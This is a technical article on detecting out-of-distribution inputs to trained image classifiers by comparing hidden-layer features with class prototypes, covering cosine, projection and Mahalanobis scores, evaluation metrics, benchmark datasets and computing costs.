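# Layer-wise out-of-distribution detection in trained classifiers by similarity to class averages

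## What out-of-distribution detection asks and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. The model is usually a neural network that classifies each input into one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten classes even to a picture of a mountain. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and marks each input as ID or OOD, so that whoever runs the system can discard the classifier's answer for an OOD input or pass the input to a person.

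*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the examples of a diagnostic model that receives images from an unfamiliar scanner and an inspection system that classifies foreign material as food. Such failures are easy to miss because a wrong label looks the same as a correct one.

One family of detectors compares an input's hidden-layer activations with the average activations of each training class, and takes a poor match as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers disagree about which layers to use. Some score a single late layer, some score every layer and add the scores, and some model the layers together.

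### What counts as out-of-distribution

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors. Roughly, a joint distribution of inputs and labels is OOD relative to a reference distribution if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the reference has almost none. An image of a car is therefore OOD for an animal classifier, because an image paired with the label "car" has zero probability in the animal data.

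An input can be unusual in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a class the classifier was not trained on. Under covariate shift, it belongs to a training class but its appearance has changed, as in a blurred photograph of a dog. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as ID because its correct label is still one the classifier can give. However, a detector that works from activations has no access to the true label, and blur changes activations too. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of training classes to the ID test data, most detectors did markedly worse, which suggests that they flag changed appearance as well as new classes.

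### Why the classifier's own confidence can mislead

The obvious signal of unfamiliarity is the classifier's confidence. A classifier's last step produces one number per class, the logit $f_k$ for class $k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into values that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

The largest $p_k$ is the confidence. The formula has no term for "none of these classes", so the probabilities of the known classes always sum to 1. The exponential also exaggerates differences between logits. With ten classes, one logit of 5 and nine of 0 give a confidence of 94%, and doubling every logit raises it to 99.96%.

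Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, also found high confidence on real photographs. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

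Hein and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network, multiplying almost any input by a growing factor pushes the softmax confidence toward 100%. A ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides its input space into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows linearly with the factor, so the confidence approaches 100%.

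Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but it still points to a practical weakness. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until their CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of about 8. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

Confidence is still useful for detection because a detector needs only a difference between ID and OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs, even where it is high on both. Their digit classifier was confident about noise images, but its confidence was still higher for a digit than for a noise image about 90% of the time. The maximum softmax probability therefore became the standard baseline. However, it compares the classes only with one another, so an input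 can lie far on the "cat" side of the boundary between "cat" and "dog" and still be nowhere near the cats in the training set. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave this as a reason to detect OOD inputs from the network's features instead of its output.

### The network as a chain of layers

A deep classifier is a chain of functions, each of which takes the previous one's output. Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the representation of an input $x$ at layer $\ell$ as

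$$z_\ell = (f_\ell \circ f_{\ell-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1)(x)$$

where $f_1$ here stands for the first layer, $f_2$ for the second, and so on. A final step turns the output of the last hidden layer, known as the penultimate layer, into logits.

In a convolutional network, the common design for images, a layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel's entries measure how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) averages each channel over all its positions to get a vector of manageable size. For a layer with 256 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, this reduces 16,384 activations to 256. The resulting feature vector measures how much of each pattern the image contains, but not where it occurs. Dadalto and colleagues keep each channel's maximum instead, and Krumpl and colleagues average over the patches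 in transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The mean feature vector of one training class at one layer is that class's prototype.

Early and late layers respond to different things. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, using a large set of images with labels for colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit in a network, they took the image areas where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how well those areas overlapped with each labelled concept. In AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, 57 of the 96 units in the first layer matched a concept, of which 36 matched a colour, 19 a texture and 2 an object. In the fifth layer, 194 of the 256 units matched a concept, including 114 that matched an object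 and 12 that matched a colour.

The change is gradual, and the third layer already had 109 object units, alongside 44 for colour and 64 for texture. The counts depend on the list of concepts, since a unit that detects something outside the list counts as uninterpretable. The overall trend still matters for detection. A microscope slide may be distinguishable from a classifier's training photographs by colour and texture alone, while an unknown breed of animal may have ordinary fur and differ only in its combination of parts. There is no obvious reason why both should stand out most clearly at the same depth.

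### The three steps of a layer-wise detector

Dadalto and colleagues describe the design of such detectors as three steps:

1. At each layer, compare the input's feature vector with the feature vectors of the training examples at that layer, using a measure such as cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance.
2. Reduce the results of these comparisons to a single number, the score.
3. Set a threshold on the score and decide.

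In the detectors considered here, the first step usually compares the input with the class prototypes and keeps one number per layer, the layer score. The detectors differ mostly in the second step, aggregation. A detector that uses one late layer has nothing to aggregate, while one that uses every layer needs a rule for adding up the scores and a weight for each layer. A detector that models the layers together can instead join the feature vectors first and then make a single comparison.

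In the third step, the detector uses a score $S(x)$ that is higher for more familiar inputs, and labels the input ID if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and OOD otherwise. Setting the threshold $\tau$ requires only ID data. It is typically chosen so that 95% of held-out ID images score at or above it. The rate of false alarms, meaning ID inputs labeled OOD, is then about 5%, as long as the inputs in use resemble the held-out ones. Measuring how many OOD inputs the detector misses requires OOD examples, and the result holds only for the kind of example used.

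Detectors of this sort are usually post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained network without changing its weights. The classifier keeps its accuracy and needs no further training. Other methods change the training so that OOD inputs become easier to detect. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, training methods did better on small datasets, while post-hoc methods took the top places on the largest, ImageNet-1k.

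### Measuring a detector

Lee et al., Gul et al. and Krumpl et al. all treat ID as the positive class, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts as ID. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as ID, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share that it rejects. With a low threshold, the detector accepts nearly every input, so TPR and FPR are both high. Raising the threshold lowers both.

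FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lee and colleagues instead report the TNR at 95% TPR, which is 100% minus FPR95, so an FPR95 of 20% corresponds to a TNR of 80%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures detection performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a more ID-like score than a randomly chosen OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

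Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. These form six pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD images, and the ID image at 0.6 scores higher than only the OOD image at 0.3. The ID image therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. To accept at least 95% of the three ID images, the detector has to accept all three, so its threshold can be no higher than 0.6. At 0.6 it also accepts one of the two OOD images, so FPR95 is 50%.

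Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching both OOD images means flagging every image with a score up to 0.7. This includes one of the three ID images, so the FPR95 is 33%. The AUROC stays at 83% because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the order within every pair unchanged. The difference in convention therefore prevents direct comparison of FPR95 figures, but not of AUROC figures.

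A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold someone would use. Lee and colleagues tested the softmax baseline on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the OOD data. The AUROC was 89.9%, but the TNR at 95% TPR was only 32.5%, meaning the detector accepted about two-thirds of the house numbers as in-distribution.

Both measures are also unaffected by how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector with 95% TPR and 90% TNR receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It catches 90 of the OOD inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

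### The datasets, and near and far OOD

Benchmarks normally take one whole dataset as ID and others, with different classes, as OOD. A few datasets recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 has small colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. SVHN contains the photographs of house numbers already mentioned. ImageNet-1k has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Textures has 5,640 images of surface patterns. iNaturalist contains photographs of living species, and Dadalto and colleagues use a version with 10,000 images as OOD data for ImageNet-1k.

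Two newer benchmarks use medical and industrial images instead of everyday photographs. OpenMIBOOD covers tissue slides, endoscopic video and brain scans. ICONIC-444 covers industrial inspection, with tasks such as recognising almonds and wheat.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), drew the line by type of shift. Its near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in their classes, and its far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. The groupings in current use look like this:

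| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | SVHN, Textures, handwritten digits, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | SVHN, Textures, handwritten digits, scenes |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| OpenMIBOOD, tissue slides | Slides from other domains of the same collection | Cell images from two other collections |
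| ICONIC-444 | Food products outside the task | Non-food objects |

"Near" and "far" do not mean quite the same thing in every row. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of images, so their classes differ but their style hardly does. Because ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other classes are "near", and grouped the OOD sets by how hard they were to detect. A lower near-OOD score on ImageNet-1k therefore results partly from how the groups were defined. For the tissue slides, near-OOD means a change of domain, which is closer to the covariate shift that Zhang and colleagues would count as ID. Krumpl and colleagues add a third group, extreme-OOD, for inputs unrelated to the task, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet-1k classifier.

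Some OOD sets overlap with the in-distribution classes or contain artefacts that make detection easier. Dadalto and colleagues note that a few categories in Textures overlap with ImageNet-1k classes, but they kept them so that their results could be compared with earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a set of scene photographs, that earlier papers had used, because resizing had left visible artefacts and a detector could score well by picking up those alone.

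## How similarity to the training classes is computed at one layer

To score an input at one layer, a detector pools the layer's activations into a feature vector, compares that vector with each class prototype and, in most versions, keeps the best match. It computes the prototypes only once, from labelled training images.

At a single layer, published detectors differ most in how they compare an input with the class averages. The usual measures are cosine similarity, scalar projection and Mahalanobis distance, which can rank the same three inputs in three different orders.

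### Where to read the activations

A convolutional network repeats a short sequence of operations: a convolution, which matches learned patterns against each position; batch normalisation, which rescales each channel; and a ReLU. Designers group these sequences into blocks, and in a residual network (ResNet) each block adds its result to its input. Lee and colleagues read the activations at the end of each block.

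Dadalto and colleagues also use the outputs at the ends of blocks. On ResNet-50 they take six vectors: one after each of the four stages of blocks, one from the network's own pooled features, and the logits. When they instead used the output of every convolution inside the blocks of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the scores became noisy from one operation to the next. In one block of DenseNet-121, the scores varied widely even among in-distribution images. They suggest smoothing such scores or dropping the most variable ones.

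Other methods use activations from inside the blocks. *Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wilson, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) takes activations from 76 places in a 28-layer network. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) computes a score after every operation of a ResNet-18 trained on chest X-rays. AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation just before it. The paper then splits the network into four sections and sums the scores within each. Keeping only the scores that followed a ReLU raised the AUROC for X-rays with pacemakers, which the network had never seen, by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The gain is small, but keeping only these scores takes no extra work, and methods that read the end of a ResNet block already do so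 because those blocks end in a ReLU.

Besides its patch vectors, a vision transformer has a vector called the class token, which collects information from the patches and is used for the final classification. Dadalto and colleagues take the class token after each of the transformer's 12 layers, so they don't need to pool the patch vectors. The class token starts out identical for every image, so in the first layers it may hold less information about the image than the patch vectors do.

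### Average or maximum pooling

Let $h_{j,a,b}(x)$ be the activation of channel $j$ at row $a$ and column $b$, on a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Average pooling and maximum pooling are then

$$z_j(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{b=1}^{W} h_{j,a,b}(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad z_j(x) = \max_{a,b}\, h_{j,a,b}(x)$$

A channel's average and maximum can differ sharply in what they capture. Suppose one channel on an 8-by-8 grid has the value 0.1 everywhere, and another has 6.4 at a single position and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.1, but their maxima are 0.1 and 6.4. *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that averages suit features spread evenly over the image and maxima suit sparse ones. By that rule, an average would reflect a change in overall texture well but could barely change when a small foreign object appears in one corner.

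In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue that average pooling discards information that OOD detection needs. At the penultimate layer, they tried replacing the mean with either the maximum or the mean plus a multiple of the channel's standard deviation across positions. They tested Swin-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet-1k, with a detector that measures distance to the nearest training images. Average pooling gave an FPR95 of 69.1% over five OOD datasets, and the mean plus deviation cut this to 37.2%. The maximum reduced it only to 66.7% and did worse than the mean on both scene datasets. The size of the gain may not carry over to prototypes, because this detector compares inputs with individual training images.

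Wilson and colleagues compared average and maximum pooling in a detector that uses class averages, and found little difference. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, maximum pooling raised the AUROC from 98.0% to 98.3% on a cropped version of Tiny ImageNet and from 98.8% to 99.2% on a resized one. Average pooling remains more common, and it is convenient because many networks already apply it before their final step.

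### From feature vectors to prototypes

For a class $k$ with $N_k$ training images, the plain prototype is

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z(x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training image $x_i$. Dadalto and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use this form. Gul and colleagues first scale each feature vector to length 1, then average, then scale the average to length 1 again. The first scaling gives every image an equal say in the direction of the prototype. Take a class with just two training vectors, (8, 0) and (0, 2). Their plain mean is (4, 1), which points within 14 degrees of the longer one. If both are scaled first, the mean points exactly halfway between them.

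Part of the training set is enough to compute the prototypes. Gul and colleagues varied the share of training images they averaged. On CIFAR-10, the results stopped improving at about 10%. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain came by 5%, and the results peaked near 25%. On ImageNet-1k, the AUROC levelled off at about 25%.

A mean represents a class well only if the class's vectors gather around it. Dadalto and colleagues checked this at the penultimate layer of DenseNet-121. For one ImageNet class, the mean and the median nearly coincided in most of the 20 channels they plotted. They also measured how central a point is by the smallest share of the class that a flat cut through it can leave on one side. This share was larger for the class mean than for any single training vector. The mean is therefore central, but a class made of two separate clusters could give the same results, with its mean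 in the empty space between them.

To illustrate all three measures, suppose a layer has two channels and the classifier has two classes, with prototypes $A = (4, 0)$ and $B = (0, 4)$. Three inputs have feature vectors $(8, 0)$, $(4, 2)$ and $(40, 0)$. The first is twice $A$, the second matches $A$ in the first channel but also activates the second channel, and the third is ten times $A$.

### Maximum cosine similarity

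Gul and colleagues write the score with the scaled feature vector $\tilde z(x) = z(x)/\lVert z(x)\rVert$ and the unit-length prototypes $u_k$:

$$m(x) = \max_{k}\ \tilde z(x)^\top u_k$$

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so $m(x)$ is the cosine of the smallest angle between the input and any prototype. In the example, (8, 0) and (40, 0) point in the same direction as $A$ and score 1. The vector (4, 2) scores $4/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.89.

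In practice, cosines fall in a narrow range. In the last three stages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Gul and colleagues found in-distribution cosines sharply peaked near 1.0 and OOD cosines mostly between about 0.75 and 0.90. The OOD values are high because feature vectors have no negative entries after a ReLU, so no cosine can fall below zero and even unrelated vectors tend to have high cosines. For example, two long vectors whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

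Wilson and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the layer's mean activation over the training set before computing any cosines. For example, the vectors (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995. Subtracting their average, (10.5, 10.5), makes them point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. However, an input close to the overall mean becomes a very short vector, and small fluctuations can completely change its direction.

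Angles are easy to inspect. Wilson and colleagues examined images at different angles from the CIFAR-10 truck class, using a descriptor that joins several layers of a specially trained network. Images within 15 degrees looked much like trucks. Those between 15 and 30 degrees still resembled vehicles, and most of those beyond 30 degrees did not.

### Softmax-weighted scalar projection

The scalar projection of a vector onto a prototype is the length of its shadow on the line through that prototype. It equals the cosine multiplied by the vector's own length. Dadalto and colleagues compute it for every class and take a weighted average, with the classifier's softmax probabilities $p_k(x)$ as weights:

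$$d(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\frac{z(x)^\top \mu_k}{\lVert \mu_k\rVert} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\lVert z(x)\rVert \cos\theta_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the input and prototype $k$. The projections of the three example inputs onto $A$ are 8, 4 and 40. The projection of $A$ onto itself is 4, so by this measure an input can match a class better than the class's own average does.

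The weights at every layer are the same probabilities from the end of the network, so the score depends on the confidence that the detector was supposed to replace. If the classifier is nearly certain that a noise image is a cat, the score at each layer is essentially the projection onto the cat prototype, even if the activations there resemble another class more. Suppose the vector at some middle layer is (8, 0). The score is 8 with all the weight on $A$, 4 with the weight split evenly, and 0.8 with 90% of the weight on $B$.

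Overconfidence affects this score less than it affects the softmax baseline. Because the weights always sum to 1, high confidence only selects a class prototype, and the activations must still match that prototype for the score to be high. When the classifier is uncertain, the score usually falls because classes that match poorly enter the average.

### Minimum Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much the training images ordinarily vary. Lee and colleagues estimate a covariance matrix, which records the variance of each channel and how each pair of channels varies together:

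$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \big(z(x_i)-\mu_k\big)\big(z(x_i)-\mu_k\big)^\top$$

with $N$ the total number of training images. All classes share this matrix, which is why it has the name tied covariance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, point out that it is the average of the classes' own covariance matrices, weighted by class size. The squared distance to class $k$ and the layer score are then

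$$d_k(x) = \big(z(x)-\mu_k\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(z(x)-\mu_k\big), \qquad M(x) = -\min_k d_k(x)$$

Because of the minus sign, a higher score means the input is more similar to the training classes. Lee and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution.

If the channels vary independently, $\hat\Sigma$ has entries only on its diagonal, and the formula reduces to the squared difference in each channel divided by that channel's variance, summed over all channels. Suppose the variances are 4 for the first channel and 0.25 for the second. The input (8, 0) differs from $A$ by 4 in the first channel, which gives $16/4 = 4$. The input (4, 2) differs by only 2, but in the channel that hardly varies, which gives $4/0.25 = 16$. The input (40, 0) gives $36^2/4 = 324$. Entries off the diagonal account for channels that vary together, so an input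 counts as distant if it raises only one of two channels that normally rise together.

The deviations are measured from each class's own mean. If they were measured from the overall mean, differences between classes would count as ordinary variation, and the measure would discount the directions that tell classes apart. In the example with equally common classes, the squared distance between $A$ and $B$ is 68 under the tied covariance but would be 3.8 under a covariance computed around the overall mean.

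Anthony and Kamnitsas use a variant in which each class has its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, estimated only from that class's images. This suits classes whose features spread in different ways. However, a class with unusually varied images gives small distances to almost every input, so it tends to have the smallest distance. Each matrix is also estimated from fewer images. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, which is too few for an invertible matrix over 512 channels.

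pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis*, a module in a software library of OOD detectors, implements the tied version for several layers. It averages each channel, computes the class means, and sums the products of deviations into one shared matrix. It then adds 0.000001 to each diagonal entry to help keep the matrix invertible, and stores the inverse. The code omits the division by $N$ and halves the distances, which changes the scale of the scores but hardly affects their order.

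### What each measure rewards

The table shows the example, with straight-line distance for comparison. The projections are for the case where the classifier puts all its weight on $A$, which is the better match for all three inputs under every measure.

| Feature vector | Cosine with A | Projection onto A | Straight-line distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
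| (4, 2) | 0.89 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| (40, 0) | 1 | 40 | 36 | 324 |

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it gives (8, 0) and (40, 0) the same score. Projection increases with length, so it ranks (40, 0) as the most familiar of the three. Mahalanobis distance places (40, 0) far outside the training data. It also reverses the order of the other two relative to straight-line distance, because it gives more weight to differences in directions where training images vary little.

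The right behaviour depends on what vector length indicates in a given network. Projection makes sense if unfamiliar images activate the learned patterns weakly and so produce short vectors. Müller and Hein cite earlier work that found this, but report that it does not hold in general.

Length also causes problems for Mahalanobis distance, though less visibly. Halving (4, 2) to (2, 1) leaves its direction unchanged but cuts its squared distance to $A$ from 16 to 5. A vector of zeros has a squared distance of 4, the same as (8, 0), so an image that activates nothing would score as quite similar to $A$. Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, short feature vectors got small distances whether the image was in-distribution or not, so the detector accepted many OOD images. They connect this to failures on plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce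 weak activations. In 17 simple synthetic tests, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images in ten tests with SwinV2 and in 14 with another transformer.

The remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before estimating the means and the covariance. Both networks then passed all 17 tests. Over 44 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it improved on all but three. Two of the exceptions were transformers whose feature lengths already varied little, so scaling had little to correct. The scaled version ignores length, as cosine similarity does, but still weighs departures from the mean by direction. It can no longer reject (40, 0), because scaling makes that point identical to a scaled $A$.

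### How the measures compare in practice

Lee and colleagues tested whether using the covariance improves detection in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance, separated the two datasets better than straight-line distance to the class means or softmax confidence did.

Dadalto and colleagues report that, at the penultimate layer of DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet-1k, the weighted projection had an average AUROC of 90.5% over four OOD datasets, compared with 64.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Nearly all of the difference came from the photographs of species and scenes. On Textures the two scores were close, at 90.7% and 88.3%. Mahalanobis distance did better with a vision transformer. When they kept their own rule for combining layers and replaced only the projection with Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC rose from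 86.8% to 88.8%.

Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis distance on scaled features beat cosine similarity in every case they considered. They tested the last layer before the logits and had over a million ImageNet images for estimating one covariance matrix, so their result may not hold at other layers or on smaller datasets.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. For plain Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50, with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data and the same four OOD collections, Dadalto and colleagues report an average AUROC of 63.5%, while Gul and colleagues report 83.6%. This 20-point gap, for nominally the same detector, is larger than most gaps between measures. Only comparisons within one study, on one trained network, are much use for judging the measures themselves, and those so far suggest that the best choice depends on the network.

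### What choosing the nearest class adds

Cosine and Mahalanobis detectors normally keep only the score for the closest class. At the penultimate layer, that class can also serve as the predicted label. Lee and colleagues found that labelling inputs this way with Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's softmax output on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

The discarded distances can also hold information there. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, sorted each input's distances to all classes for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In-distribution images were close to one class and far from all the others, while OOD images were fairly far from every class, with no clear minimum. In the example, (8, 0) similarly has squared distances of 4 to $A$ and 80 to $B$, while (4, 2) has 16 and 20. Kim and Yoon add the variance of the distances across classes to the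 score. Variance alone would be unsafe because (40, 0) is far from both classes, with distances of 324 and 464, but has a higher variance than (8, 0). Their detector avoids this problem by also using the minimum distance and scaling the features to length 1.

They explain the pattern by neural collapse, a tendency late in training for each class's penultimate features to contract around their mean while the class means spread out to equal distances from one another. Spacing $K$ class means equally requires at least $K-1$ channels. A vision transformer with 768 channels has too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the contrast between in-distribution and OOD images is weaker in that model.

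There is no comparable reason to expect well-separated classes in early layers. Their units respond largely to colours and textures, which many classes share, so the class means may lie close together relative to the spread of the images. In that case $d_k(x)$ is nearly the same for every $k$, and the minimum over classes is roughly the distance to the average training image. The layer score can still detect an image with unusual colours or textures, but it then measures how typical the image is of the whole training set, and the labels used to build the prototypes have almost no effect on it. The softmax weights in the projection also have little effect if all the prototypes point in nearly the same direction.

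Wilson and colleagues subtract the layer mean, which makes cosine similarity more sensitive to differences between class means. This subtraction does not change Mahalanobis distance, which depends only on the difference between the input and each prototype.

### Storage and computing cost

For a layer with $D$ channels and $K$ classes, the prototypes consist of $KD$ numbers, which are all that cosine similarity and projection need. Mahalanobis distance also needs a matrix of $D^2$ numbers, or $K$ such matrices if each class has its own.

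| Measure | Numbers stored per layer | 512 channels, 10 classes | 2,048 channels, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine or projection | $KD$ | 5,120 | 2.0 million |
| Mahalanobis, tied covariance | $KD + D^2$ | 267,264 | 6.2 million |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | $KD + KD^2$ | 2.6 million | 4.2 billion |

The tied covariance also saves computation. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

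$$d_k(x) = z^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; 2\,\mu_k^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_k^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

where $z$ is short for $z(x)$. The detector computes $\hat\Sigma^{-1}z$ once per input and reuses it for every class, and the last term is a constant that it can store in advance. With separate matrices it has to repeat the expensive product $K$ times. The first term is the same for all classes, so it has no influence on which class is nearest, but it does affect how far away the nearest class is.

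Adding a new class takes little computation under any of the measures. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and update the shared covariance, without retraining the network.

The projection's weights come from the network's final output, so the detector must store the feature vectors of all layers until the input has passed through the whole network. Cosine and Mahalanobis scores can be computed for each layer as soon as it has run.

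The extra running time depends on the network and the code. Wilson and colleagues' method took 7.0 seconds on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 6.0 seconds for classification alone, even though it reads values at 76 places in the network. Another detector, which records the correlations between all pairs of channels, took 31.4 seconds. Its computation grows with the square of the number of channels, while theirs grows linearly.

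Dadalto and colleagues found that, on ImageNet models, their projection took 1.15 times as long as a plain forward pass for ResNet-50, 1.61 times for DenseNet-121 and 2.15 times for a vision transformer. Mahalanobis distance took 1.18, 1.54 and 2.12 times as long. These similar results may not reflect the time per layer, because their Mahalanobis baseline elsewhere in the paper uses only the penultimate layer. They also describe the benchmark as naive. Simple implementations can also waste time. For example, the module in pytorch-ood reruns the network from the input for each layer it scores, although saving the activations during a single pass would be enough.

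## The view that one late layer is enough

The simplest design scores only the penultimate layer. Lee and colleagues first proposed Mahalanobis scores for features at several depths, but Müller and Hein note that researchers have since moved to using the penultimate features alone.

One reason is that this layer separates the classes well. Because the last step of a classifier is linear, training has to arrange the penultimate features so that flat boundaries can divide the classes. When Lee and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of these features for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the ten classes formed clearly separate groups. A class average describes a compact group better than a group that overlaps with others.

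A detector with one score also needs no aggregation rule, and a bad rule can hurt detection more than the extra layers help. Dadalto and colleagues fed the layer scores of a DenseNet-121 into four standard outlier detection methods. The methods' average AUROCs ranged from 80.1% to 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for the penultimate layer alone. Their own rule for combining layers reached 92.4%, so the other layers did hold useful information, but the gain was only 1.9 points.

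A single layer can also detect OOD inputs well. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 93.9% from Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer, compared with 89.9% from softmax confidence. They then changed every pixel slightly, in whichever direction reduced the distance to the nearest class, and scored the altered image. This widened the gap between ID and OOD scores, raising the AUROC to 98.3% and the TNR at 95% TPR from 54.5% to 92.3%. Finding the direction requires an extra backward pass through the network for each input.

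### From Gaussian classes to the softmax

The theoretical argument for this layer is a link between Mahalanobis distance and the softmax. Suppose the feature vectors of each class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$, and all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$. The density of class $k$ at $z$ is then a constant times $e^{-d_k/2}$, where $d_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to $\mu_k$. The constant depends only on $\Sigma$, so it is the same for every class. If a share $q_k$ of all inputs belongs to class $k$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class given the features:

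$$p(k\mid z) = \frac{q_k\, e^{-d_k/2}}{\sum_r q_r\, e^{-d_r/2}}, \qquad d_k = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

The term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ does not depend on the class, so it contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, and cancels. What remains is

$$p(k\mid z) = \frac{e^{w_k^\top z + b_k}}{\sum_r e^{w_r^\top z + b_r}}, \qquad w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac12\,\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log q_k$$

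This is exactly a softmax over linear logits, the form of a classifier's last step. The covariance must be tied because if each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic term would differ between classes and would not cancel.

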